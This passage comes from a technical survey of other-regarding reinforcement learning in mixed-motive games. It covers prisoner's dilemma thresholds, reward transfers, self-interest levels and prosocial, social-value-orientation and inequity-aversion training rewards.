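# Other-regarding learning in mixed-motive games: training agents to weight their co-players' objectives, and how it fails

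## Background: games, learning agents and weighted objectives

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect more reward over time. When several agents learn in one environment, each agent's reward depends on what the other agents, its co-players, do. Their interests may coincide completely, as on a team, or conflict completely, as in chess. Games between these extremes are called mixed-motive games. In these games, agents that each pursue their own reward can all end up with less than they could have had.

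One remedy is other-regarding learning, in which the designer trains each agent on a mixture of its own reward and its co-players' rewards, in proportions that stay fixed or change as the agents learn. Game theory explains what goes wrong among selfish agents, and a game with two players and two actions is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

### A prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The story about prisoners and confessions came later, from the mathematician Albert Tucker. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) build a version from two rules: a player who defects gains 1 for itself, and a player who cooperates gives 3 to the other player. The rules yield these payoffs, with player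 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action with the highest payoff for a player, given what the co-player does. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is therefore the best response either way, which makes it a dominant action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, because in any other cell at least one player can gain 1 by switching to defection.

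Total welfare is the unweighted sum of the players' payoffs. It is 6 when both players cooperate, 4 when one defects and 2 when both defect, so the only equilibrium has the lowest total welfare. The sum does not depend on how the payoffs are divided, so an outcome of (0, 4) counts the same as (2, 2) would.

The price of anarchy measures how much the players lose by ending up at an equilibrium. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), a paper about agents that learn how far to share each other's losses, defines it as the total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss that any combination of strategies achieves. A loss is a reward with its sign reversed, so minimising a loss is the same as maximising a reward. Papers in this field use whichever suits their mathematics.

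The price of anarchy requires positive losses. Flipping the signs in the table gives a total loss of −2 for mutual defection and −6 for mutual cooperation, so the ratio is one third, although it should never fall below 1. Adding a constant to each loss fixes this, but the ratio then depends on the constant, even though the players' incentives don't change. If each player's loss is 5 minus its payoff, mutual defection has a total loss of 8 and mutual cooperation 4, for a price of anarchy of 2. If the loss is 10 minus the payoff, the price of anarchy is about 1.3. The ratio is therefore informative mainly where zero loss has a natural meaning, as with travel time on a road network. To handle rewards of either sign, Gemp and colleagues base their learning rule on a difference instead of a ratio. In this game the difference is 4 whatever constant is added.

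A social dilemma is a game in which each player can gain by defecting, although all prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The prisoner's dilemma is the harshest kind, and two milder ones, Stag Hunt and Chicken, recur in the literature. In Stag Hunt, each player chooses between hunting a stag, which yields a high payoff only if both hunt, and foraging, which yields a modest payoff regardless. Both hunting and both foraging are equilibria, and the difficulty is reaching the better one. In Chicken, defecting against a cooperator yields the highest payoff, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so a player who is sure the other will defect does better to cooperate.

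### How selfish agents learn to defect

None of this yet says what a learning agent will do, since it begins without knowing the payoffs. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe two main families of algorithm. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, which yields a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the algorithm moves the estimate a little towards what it has just observed:

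Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here η is the learning rate, γ is a discount on future reward, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

Policy-gradient methods skip the estimates, or use them only as an aid, and adjust the behaviour directly. If θ₁ stands for the numbers that fix agent 1's behaviour, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for its expected return given its own behaviour and its co-player's, then the "naive learner" of Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, repeats the step

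θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

where ∇V₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁, the direction in which agent 1's return rises fastest, and δ is the step size. Both kinds of learner, when trained independently, treat the co-player as a fixed part of the environment, although the co-player is learning too.

In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, let player 1 cooperate with probability x and player 2 with probability y. Player 1's expected payoff is (1 − x) + 3y. Its slope in x is −1 for any y, so every update lowers x until player 1 always defects, and player 2's updates do the same to y. Player 1's cooperation adds 3 to player 2's payoff, (1 − y) + 3x, but player 1's gradient doesn't include this gain, even though the slope of total welfare in x is +2.

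In repeated play, a selfish learner can gain by cooperating, because its co-player may cooperate in return. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies a game in which cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by c and raises the co-player's by b. (The game above is the case c = 1 and b = 3, with 1 added to every payoff.) Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates and with probability q after the learner defects. The difference r = p − q is the co-player's degree of reciprocity. One more unit of cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by c and brings r units of cooperation in return, each worth b, so the gradient favours cooperation when br > c and defection when br < c. With the payoffs above, r must exceed one third for the gradient to favour cooperation. Unconditional defectors and unconditional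 cooperators both have r = 0, so the gradient favours defection against either.

Most selfish learners never encounter enough reciprocity in each other to sustain cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners with random starting strategies and a common learning rate. The learners first became much less likely to cooperate after a defection, and then the whole population converged on unconditional defection. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners 50 times on a repeated dilemma where the payoff per round is −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The learners' average payoff was −1.98 per round.

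This rule has exceptions, but they are recent, so older papers tend to overstate it. Wolfe and Plotkin also ran their population with learning rates that varied widely between agents. Slow learners kept reciprocating through the early collapse, and the population settled on a forgiving form of tit-for-tat with nearly the best possible total payoff. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied pairs of Q-learners that remember one round and never stop exploring. These pairs do not settle permanently on one strategy, but under some combinations of payoffs and learning settings they spend more time in cooperative strategies than in defection. The strategy that competes with defection there is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that worked and changes one that did not. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement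 learning paradigm* (2026) describes the same strategy among learners that use past experience, and a return to defection among those that ignore it. Selfish learning therefore always leads to defection in the single-round game, and usually does in the repeated one.

### Coins, Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Cooperating in a matrix game means choosing a single action labelled "cooperate", whereas in a sequential social dilemma the agents move around a grid for hundreds or thousands of steps and have to discover a course of behaviour that achieves cooperation. Much of the experimental evidence comes from three such environments. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in all three with the same policy-gradient algorithm, once on individual rewards and once on a common reward that every agent shares. The gap between the two results shows how much reward the group loses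 when each agent learns only from its own.

**Coins** has two players, each with its own colour, and coins of both colours. Picking up any coin earns a player 1, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone, giving up 1 per coin to spare the other a loss of 2. If both players pick up every coin they can, their gains and losses cancel and each has an expected return of zero. Selfish training gave a mean return of 39, compared with 164 under the common reward.

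**Clean Up** usually has seven players, who each get a reward of 1 for every apple they eat in an orchard. Apples grow only while a nearby river stays fairly clean, and pollution builds up steadily. Cleaning earns no reward, and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) points out that it also takes an agent away from the apples, because the river is some distance from the orchard. The benefit goes to whoever is in the orchard at the time. Guo and colleagues found that apples grew only when at least three agents cleaned. Their selfish agents ended with a return of 0, compared with 970 under the common reward.

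In **Commons Harvest**, by contrast, the apples are there from the start and the danger is eating them too fast. Each apple again earns 1. In the *SocialJax* version, an eaten apple grows back with a probability of 0.025 per step if at least three others remain close by, 0.005 if two remain, 0.001 if one remains, and never if none does. Cooperating means passing up an apple now so that apples regrow faster for everyone who can reach the patch, including the agent that waited. In the open version of the map, agents trained selfishly had a return of 67, and those trained on the common reward had a return of 420.

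*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of group size by adding selfish learners to Commons Harvest one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven depleted the patches. An agent that picks an apple keeps the whole gain but bears only its own share of the lost regrowth, and that share shrinks as more players join.

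### The weighted objective

Since the trouble in each of these games is a benefit to others that never enters the learner's gradient, the direct fix is to put it there. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, train agent 1 to maximise

U₁ = (1 − α) R₁ + α R₂

where R₁ and R₂ are the material payoffs, the rewards that the game itself gives the two players, and α is the weight on others. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 counts both payoffs equally, and one with α = 1 is selfless. In the prisoner's dilemma above, α = 0.5 changes the slope of player 1's objective in x from −1 to +1, so the same learning rule that drove it to defect now drives it to cooperate (a smaller weight would already do). With more than two players the second term becomes an average or a sum over the others. The choice matters,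 because a sum grows with the group and can swamp the agent's own payoff.

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that an agent whose weight α on its co-player's payoff is close to 1 may learn behaviour that is bad for itself and wasteful overall, since it will give up a large payoff to bring its co-player a small one. If α is at most 0.5, the agent accepts a loss only when its co-player gains more than the agent loses.

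### Preference, transfer and reciprocity

An agent trained on U₁ has a preference about its co-player's reward. This preference changes what the agent learns to do, but not its material payoff for any given outcome. If the agent cooperates and the co-player defects, its objective at α = 0.5 is 2, but its material payoff is still 0.

A reward transfer moves actual reward between players. In Willis and colleagues' 2023 scheme, each player keeps a share s of what it earns and commits the rest to the others. If two players both keep the share s, player 1 maximises sR₁ + (1 − s)R₂ and player 2 maximises sR₂ + (1 − s)R₁, which is the weighted objective with α = 1 − s. Reward transfer and the weighted objective then produce the same training signal, so they are easy to confuse.

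A preference gives its holder a reason to cooperate, whereas a transfer gives the co-player one, so the two lead to different outcomes when only one player adopts them. Suppose only player 1 has a preference, with α = 0.4. Cooperation becomes its dominant action, the selfish player 2 still defects, and the payoffs are 0 and 4. If player 1 is also selfish but commits to hand over 40% of its earnings, player 2 cooperates, because doing so lowers its payoff by 1 but returns 40% of the 3 it gives player 1, or 1.2. Player 1 receives no transfer, so it defects. The payoffs are 4 and 0 before the transfer and 2.4 and 1.6 after it, which leaves both players better off than under mutual defection.

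Willis and colleagues favour transfers partly because a self-interested party can have a reason to agree to one, but may have none to adopt a preference for someone else's reward. This objection to changing preferences is strong where rival owners train the agents and much weaker where one designer trains them all. Transfers, however, require a currency that all players value equally and a way to make the commitment binding.

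Reciprocity can produce cooperation without payments or a preference for the co-player's welfare. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move, so a selfish agent may cooperate with it because defecting in one round leads to defection in the next. Foerster and colleagues obtained reciprocity from agents with α = 0 by having each one account for how its behaviour would change the co-player's next learning step, a technique known as opponent shaping. Pairs of these agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of full cooperation.

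An agent that cares about its co-player and a selfish agent that reciprocates can behave identically while the game continues. They differ in a round that both players know is the last, where the selfish agent defects because its co-player can no longer retaliate. Reciprocity also doesn't rule out mutual defection, which remains an equilibrium of the repeated game alongside the cooperative ones, so learners can still converge to it. If both players put enough weight on each other's payoffs, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

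## How weighting a co-player's payoff changes the equilibria of a prisoner's dilemma

How much weight is enough depends on what cooperation costs and what it gives. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its co-player 3. An agent with weight α on its co-player's payoff maximises (1 − α)R₁ + αR₂. When it switches from defecting to cooperating, R₁ falls by 1 and R₂ rises by 3, so its objective changes by

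−(1 − α) + 3α = 4α − 1

This is positive when α is above 1/4. The co-player's action doesn't appear in the calculation, because in this game the cost and the benefit of cooperating are the same whatever the co-player does. Above 1/4, cooperation is therefore a dominant action, and if both agents are above 1/4, mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium. The table gives the agent's objective in each situation, for three values of α:

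| Agent, co-player | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects, cooperates | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Cooperates, defects | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Defects, defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent with α = 0.2 still defects every time, so its concern for the co-player has no effect on anyone's material payoff. An agent with α just above 1/4 cooperates, but it may take a long time to learn to. A gradient learner follows a slope of 4α − 1, which is 0.04 at α = 0.26 and −1 at α = 0. A learner with α = 0.26 therefore moves towards cooperation 25 times more slowly than a selfish one moves away from it, which is a reason to set α above 1/4 by some margin.

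Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its co-player's by b. An agent that puts weight α on its co-player's payoff and 1 − α on its own then cooperates when α > c/(b + c), or equivalently when α/(1 − α) > c/b. The ratio α/(1 − α) is how much the agent values a unit of its co-player's reward relative to a unit of its own. A selfish learner cooperates only if its co-player's reciprocity r exceeds the same threshold, c/b. When an other-regarding agent faces a reciprocating co-player, each unit of cooperation brings r units in return, which give the agent br and lower the co-player's payoff by cr. The agent therefore gains from cooperating when (1 − α)(br − c) + α(b − cr) > 0. If b = 3c, a co-player with r = 0.2 is too unresponsive to make a selfish learner cooperate, but it halves the weight that an other-regarding learner needs, from 1/4 to 1/8.

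Willis and colleagues state the threshold as a share of reward. If both players keep a share s of what they earn and give the rest to the other, cooperation is dominant when s is below 3/4. They call this limit the game's symmetrical self-interest level, written s\*. The higher it is, the more selfish the players can be and still cooperate. The level is the same if the game is repeated for a known number of rounds. No retaliation can follow the last round, so the same reasoning applies to each round before it.

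Stag Hunt and Chicken have milder temptations, but they need more weight on the co-player's payoff. In the versions that Willis and colleagues use, two hunters in Stag Hunt get 4 each, two foragers get 1 each, and a lone hunter gets 0 while the forager gets 3. In Chicken, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Both games have a self-interest level of 2/3, so α must exceed 1/3. The temptation arises against a cooperator in Chicken and against a forager in Stag Hunt. In both cases, an agent that resists it loses 1 and its co-player gains only 2.

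A smaller weight is still useful in Stag Hunt. Suppose an agent believes that its co-player will hunt with probability p. A selfish agent hunts if p is at least 1/2, and an agent with weight α hunts if p is at least (1 − 3α)/2. At α = 1/6 this threshold falls to 1/4, and at α = 1/3 the agent hunts whatever it believes. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove more generally that in any Stag Hunt, raising either player's α enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both players end up hunting.

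### When only one player cares, or only one pays

When an altruist in the prisoner's dilemma gets 0 and its selfish co-player gets 4, their total payoff is twice what mutual defection yields. The altruist's training objective is also higher, at 1.6 for α = 0.4, compared with 1 under mutual defection. Someone who tracked only that objective would see an improvement, even though the altruist's own payoff had fallen from 1 to 0.

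Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this kind of exploitation, but what happens to a lone altruist depends on the game. In Stag Hunt, an agent with α above 1/3 always hunts. A selfish co-player then does best by hunting too, so both get 4 instead of possibly being stuck at 1. In Chicken, the altruist always cooperates and the selfish player always defects. The game already had two equilibria in which the players choose different actions, and the altruist has committed itself to the one it likes less.

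A one-sided reward transfer can work with less than the 40% in the earlier example. If a selfish player gives its co-player a share t of its reward, the co-player loses 1 by cooperating and receives 3t in return, so it cooperates once t exceeds 1/3. With t just above 1/3, the giver gets about 8/3 and the recipient about 4/3. Both do better than under mutual defection for any t between 1/3 and 3/4. At the lowest workable t, the giver does better than the recipient, so neither player has a reason to wait for the other to offer the transfer.

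If both players give away a share of their payoffs, each can give a smaller share than if only one did. A player cooperates when the share it keeps of its own payoff is less than three times the share it receives of the other's, so giving away more of its payoff reduces what it gains by defecting. If both give the same share, just above 1/4 is enough. Both then cooperate, the transfers cancel, and each ends up with 3, which is better for both than the one-sided arrangement.

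This good result for the one-sided payer and recipient relies on positive rewards. Subtracting 5 from every payoff leaves the incentives unchanged, but mutual defection now yields −4 each. A player that commits to share a third of its reward is now sharing a third of a loss. The co-player, who still cooperates, ends up with about −5.3 and would refuse the arrangement if it could. Shifting the payoffs can therefore change whether a player would accept a one-sided transfer, even though it doesn't change the thresholds for cooperation.

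### A dilemma without a threshold

In the matrix game, agents defect fully until α passes 1/4, then switch to full cooperation. The switch is abrupt because each increase in cooperation reduces the agent's own payoff by the same amount and raises its co-player's by the same amount, so an agent that prefers some cooperation to none prefers full cooperation. In many real problems, however, each further contribution requires a larger sacrifice.

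Gemp and colleagues recast the prisoner's dilemma with smooth losses, originally so that they could extend it to many players without an enormous payoff table. With two players, each chooses a number, x₁ or x₂, and the losses are

f₁ = x₁² + (x₂ − 1)²
f₂ = x₂² + (x₁ − 1)²

Each player wants its own number to be 0 and the other player's to be 1. Selfish players both choose 0 and lose 1 each. The total loss is lowest when both choose 1/2 and lose 1/2 each, so the price of anarchy is 2.

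An agent that places weight α on its co-player minimises (1 − α)f₁ + αf₂. The derivative of this objective with respect to x₁ is 2(1 − α)x₁ + 2α(x₁ − 1), which simplifies to 2(x₁ − α). The agent therefore chooses a degree of cooperation x₁ = α, whatever its co-player does.

| α | Loss to each if both have this weight | Agent's loss if its co-player is selfish | Selfish co-player's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
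| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.06 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In this game, a small amount of concern adds little to an agent's own loss. When only one agent weights its co-player's loss, α = 0.1 raises its own loss by 0.01 and lowers its co-player's by 0.19, while α = 0.5 raises its own by 0.25 and lowers its co-player's by 0.75. Beyond 0.5, going further raises the agent's loss more than it lowers the co-player's, and two selfless agents each go all the way to 1, which brings their losses back to 1. This problem doesn't arise in the matrix game, where an agent can do no more than cooperate.

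The table also shows why concern for others is hard to sustain among rival owners. If the two agents have weights α₁ and α₂, agent 1's loss is α₁² + (1 − α₂)². Each owner minimises its own agent's loss by setting that agent's weight to 0, so the owners face the same dilemma in choosing weights as the agents do in choosing actions.

### More than two players

With n players, Willis and colleagues let each player keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among its co-players, who each receive a share (1 − s)/(n − 1). This scheme, which they call reward exchange, can always resolve a social dilemma as they define it, where each player's cooperation raises total welfare whatever the others do. At s = 1/n, every player receives an equal part of the total, so a player that raises the total raises its own reward. The symmetrical self-interest level therefore lies between 1/n and 1.

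The prisoner's dilemma can be extended to three players in two ways. In both, defecting still gains a player 1, and cooperating gives 3 to others. The symmetrical version splits the 3 equally between both co-players, while the cyclical version gives it all to the next player in a circle. Under reward exchange, both games have the same level, 3/5, at which each player keeps 3/5 of its own reward and receives 1/5 of each co-player's. A cooperator then loses 3/5 of 1 and gets back 1/5 of the 3 it gave away, which is the same amount whether the 3 went to one player or two.

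In the cyclical game, however, equal sharing wastes reward on a player who has no influence on the giver. Player 1's reward depends on player 3's cooperation and not on player 2's, so player 1 has no reason to pay player 2. To allow for this, Willis and colleagues use a reward transfer matrix, a table that sets out what share of each player's reward goes to each player. (Gemp and colleagues use the same kind of table for losses, the mixing matrix A.) The best one for the cyclical game is:

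| | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From player 1** | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **From player 2** | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| **From player 3** | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each row adds up to 1, so the transfers neither create nor destroy reward. A player's column gives the share it receives of each player's reward. Each player keeps 3/4 of its own reward, as in the two-player game. If player 3 cooperates, it loses 3/4 of 1 and gains 1/4 of the 3 that player 1 receives. These amounts are equal, so player 3 is just willing to cooperate.

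The general self-interest level, g\*, is the largest share that every player can keep when the transfers may take any such form. It is 3/4 in the cyclical game and remains 3/5 in the symmetrical one, where each player depends on both of the others and has to pay for the cooperation of both. Because rewards after transfers are linear in the shares, finding g\* is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves. The program maximises a number z under these conditions:

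- Each player keeps a share of at least z.
- All shares lie between 0 and 1, and each row of the matrix adds up to 1.
- For each player, and for each combination of actions by the others, cooperating yields at least as much after transfers as defecting.

In a three-player game with irregular payoffs, the program calculated that players could keep 0.487 of their rewards, compared with 0.364 under equal sharing. The last condition takes the most computation because it covers n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases for n players. A laptop took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for seventeen, with the time roughly tripling for each added player. Writing down the payoffs also becomes impractical, because a game with 30 players has about 30 billion of them. Games like Clean Up have no payoff table, so researchers have to estimate the level by training agents.

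How well targeting works in large groups depends on the structure of the game. If a cooperator's gift of 3 is spread evenly over all the co-players, the share that each player can keep is 3/(n + 2), which is 1/4 for ten players and about 3% for a hundred. Targeting doesn't help in this case because each player's cooperation benefits all the others equally. It also doesn't help when one central player, whom Willis and colleagues call the tycoon, deals separately with each of the others, because the tycoon has to reward all of them. In the cyclical game, the share stays at 3/4 for any number of players.

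Willis and colleagues also study players arranged in a circle, where each player affects every other and the effect halves with each step of distance. Players can always keep at least 3/7 of their reward, and in a large group each needs to transfer reward only to its two immediate neighbours. More distant players also affect its reward, but transfers from their own neighbours already motivate them to cooperate.

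### Making cooperation an equilibrium, or the only one

Self-interest levels set a demanding standard, since cooperation has to be the best action whatever the others do. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask for less. They give each player its own payoff plus λ times total welfare, and look for the smallest λ at which some outcome with the highest total welfare is a Nash equilibrium. That value is the game's selfishness level. (They write α for λ.)

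The selfishness level is calculated by starting from a best outcome and considering each deviation that would profit a single player. The appeal factor of a deviation is the deviator's gain divided by the resulting fall in total welfare. Deviations that gain one player a lot and barely lower the total are the hardest to deter. In the running game, defecting from mutual cooperation gains a player 1 and lowers the total by 2, so the appeal factor and the selfishness level are both 1/2.

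A selfishness level of 1/2 is equivalent to a threshold of α = 1/4. Adding half of total welfare to an agent's own payoff gives that payoff a weight of 1.5 and the co-player's a weight of 0.5, a ratio of three to one. In general, a selfishness level of λ corresponds to α = λ/(1 + 2λ). *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) defines α differently, with a weight of 1 − α on the player's own cost and α on the total cost, which puts the same threshold at 1/3. That scale stops at equal concern for everyone, so it has no equivalent of the weights above 0.5 that make an agent care more about its co-player than about itself. Thresholds from different papers therefore have to be converted to a common scale before they can be compared.

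The two standards give the same threshold in the prisoner's dilemma but different ones in Stag Hunt. Both players hunting is already an equilibrium for selfish players, so the selfishness level is 0. Both foraging is also an equilibrium until α reaches 1/3, which is the threshold under the stricter standard. The stricter standard is more useful here for someone training agents, because learners can settle on foraging and get only a quarter of the reward they would get if both hunted.

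Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but decided against it because the required λ is often infinite. In their example, two players get 1 each if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium at any λ, since a player who switches alone changes nobody's payoff. This case should worry designers less than it does theorists, because A is the better choice if the co-player has any chance of choosing it. Learners that explore will therefore leave the bad equilibrium even if they give no weight to each other's payoffs.

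When a game has several best outcomes, making them all equilibria may not be enough. Willis and colleagues take the symmetrical three-player dilemma and subtract 1 from everyone's payoff whenever all three act alike, so the total is highest when exactly one player defects. If each player keeps 3/5 of its reward, all three such outcomes are equilibria, but the players still need to settle who defects. A transfer matrix can make one of these outcomes dominant if the players agree on it beforehand, but each player then keeps only 3/11 of its reward.

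The selfishness level can also be infinite in games where other-regarding agents do quite well. In Apt and Schäfer's tragedy of the commons, players choose what fraction of a resource to take, and each one's payoff is its fraction multiplied by the fraction that nobody takes. Total welfare peaks at 1/4, when the players together take half. A player who takes slightly more than its part of that half gains in proportion to the excess, while total welfare falls only with the square of the excess. The appeal factor therefore grows without bound as the excess shrinks, and no finite λ makes the best outcome an exact equilibrium.

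Apt and Schäfer conclude that sharing welfare cannot bring players to the exact social optimum in this game, but it can bring them very close. With two players and λ = 1 (equivalently, α = 1/3), the players together take 4/7 of the resource at the equilibrium where it still has value, and total welfare is 98% of the maximum. The same is true of the smooth dilemma of Gemp and colleagues. Its best outcome requires α = 0.5, which no finite λ reaches, but at α = 0.4 each player's loss is 0.52, and the players get 96% of the possible improvement.

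### Why group size can appear to help or hurt

Willis and colleagues find that players can keep less of their reward as a group grows, while Apt and Schäfer find that the selfishness level of an n-player prisoner's dilemma falls. These results seem to conflict partly because the games differ. In the symmetrical game of Willis and colleagues, a cooperator divides a fixed amount among its co-players, however many there are. In Apt and Schäfer's version, a cooperator gives the full benefit b to every co-player, so each act of cooperation does more good in a larger group. The selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which for b = 3 and c = 1 falls from 1/2 with two players to 1/5 with three and 1/26 with ten.

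The rest of the difference comes from the two measures, which the table applies to both games. The first is the share of its own reward that each player can keep under equal sharing. The second is the weight required on each co-player's reward, as a fraction of the weight on the agent's own.

| Players | Gift of 3 split among co-players: share kept | Relative weight on each co-player | Gift of 3 to every co-player: share kept | Relative weight on each co-player |
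|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

When the gift is split, an agent has to value each co-player's reward at a third of its own, no matter how many co-players there are. Under a reward transfer, each player has only one reward to divide, so it must give more away as the group grows, reaching 97% with a hundred players. A designer who trains agents on a preference doesn't face this limit. Adding a third of the sum of the co-players' rewards to each agent's own works for any group size in this game, but adding a third of their average works only with two players.

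In a public goods game, each player contributes to a pot, which is multiplied by some factor and shared equally among all players, including the contributor. Apt and Schäfer show that the selfishness level of this game rises with the number of players. With a factor of 3, it is 0 for three players and 0.35 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 in very large groups. In a small group, contributors get back much of what they put in, so the dilemma is weak or absent, but this return shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

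### Comparable rewards and binding commitments

All of these thresholds require a unit of reward to mean the same thing for every player. Suppose we triple player 1's payoffs in the running game by recording them in units a third as large. Selfish players would behave as before. But when player 1 cooperates, it now lowers its own payoff by 3 and raises player 2's by only 3, so it needs a weight above 1/2 to cooperate. When player 2 cooperates, it lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises player 1's by 9, so it needs a weight above only 1/10. Two agents trained with α = 0.3 would both cooperate in the original game, but in the rescaled game player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates.

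Willis and colleagues analyse almost the same rescaled game and find a further problem with transfers. To make cooperation dominant, each player can keep only half of its reward. Player 2 must give the other half to player 1, but player 1 needs to give only 1/18 of its reward to player 2. The remaining 4/9 of player 1's reward cannot go back to player 1, because that would restore its reason to defect. If it goes to player 2, mutual cooperation leaves both players with 6, compared with 9 and 3 before the transfers. The self-interest level does not determine whether this is fair, which depends on whether the units measure a real difference between the players. One remedy Willis and colleagues suggest is a third party that collects the surplus and distributes it by an agreed rule, but only to players who cooperated.

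Transfers also need enforcement, because the payer gains by keeping the money once the co-player has cooperated. Willis and colleagues mention legal contracts, payments that code executes automatically, and agents that act through programs other agents can inspect in advance. A designer who builds a preference into an agent's training objective needs none of these, but training still requires the co-players' rewards as an input.

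Players may reject an agreement to make mutual transfers even if it is enforceable. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player that expects its co-player to defect has good reason to accept the agreement. But in Chicken, a player that expects its co-player to back down can get 4 by defecting, whereas under the agreement both would cooperate and it would get 3.

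## Training with fixed weights: prosocial rewards, social value orientation and inequity aversion

In games without a payoff table, such as Clean Up and Commons Harvest, designers usually set the weight on others by trial and error. They train a group of agents with fixed weights, measure how well the group does, and try again with other weights, although some methods adjust the weights during play. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) tried a range of weights on populations of 20 agents and kept the values that gave the highest total reward, 0.2 in one game and 0.1 in another.

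Results obtained this way show how a preference performs near its best setting for one particular game. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) guard against lucky runs by choosing weights on three training runs and reporting results from eight new runs, but they still tune and test on the same game.

### How the mixed reward enters the policy update

Most of the experiments below use actor-critic learning, a form of policy gradient with two components. The actor is the agent's policy π, which gives each action a probability. The critic is an estimate V(s) of the return the agent can expect from situation s. Some steps after an action, the agent calculates the action's advantage, which is how much better things went than the critic expected:

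A = u₀ + γu₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹uₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ) − V(s₀)

Here u₀, u₁ and so on are the training rewards over k steps, and γ is the discount factor for future rewards. The agent then moves the policy's parameters in the direction A ∇log π(a|s₀), which makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

For a selfish learner, u is the agent's material payoff. For an other-regarding learner, u also includes a social term based on the co-players' payoffs. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, so the critic learns to predict the combined reward. Mohamed and colleagues point out that a designer can instead add the social term directly to the advantage, leaving the reward and the critic unchanged. Either way, the term changes the average update only if it depends on what the agent did. If a co-player eats an apple that it would have eaten whatever the agent did, the resulting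 social reward adds noise to individual updates but cancels out on average.

### The three formulas

The prosocial reward is the weighted objective introduced earlier. A common version for more than two players is

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αR̄₋ᵢ

where R̄₋ᵢ is the average payoff of agent i's co-players.

Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, expresses the balance between oneself and others as an angle φ. In its linear form, the agent maximises

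Uᵢ = cos φ · Rᵢ + sin φ · R̄₋ᵢ

An agent at 0° is selfish, one at 45° counts both terms equally, and one at 90° is selfless. Since tan φ = α/(1 − α), this is the prosocial reward in different units. The threshold of α = 1/4 in the running prisoner's dilemma corresponds to about 18°.

McKee and colleagues use the angle in another way. They calculate the angle of the rewards that the players actually received, θ = arctan(R̄₋ᵢ/Rᵢ), and penalise the agent for missing a target θ\*:

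Uᵢ = Rᵢ − w|θ\* − θ|

This penalty depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so for an agent with a target of 45° it is zero whether everyone gets 3 or everyone gets 1.

Inequity aversion penalises differences in reward. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for learning agents. With N players, the formula is

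Uᵢ = Rᵢ − μ/(N−1) · Σ max(Rⱼ − Rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(Rᵢ − Rⱼ, 0)

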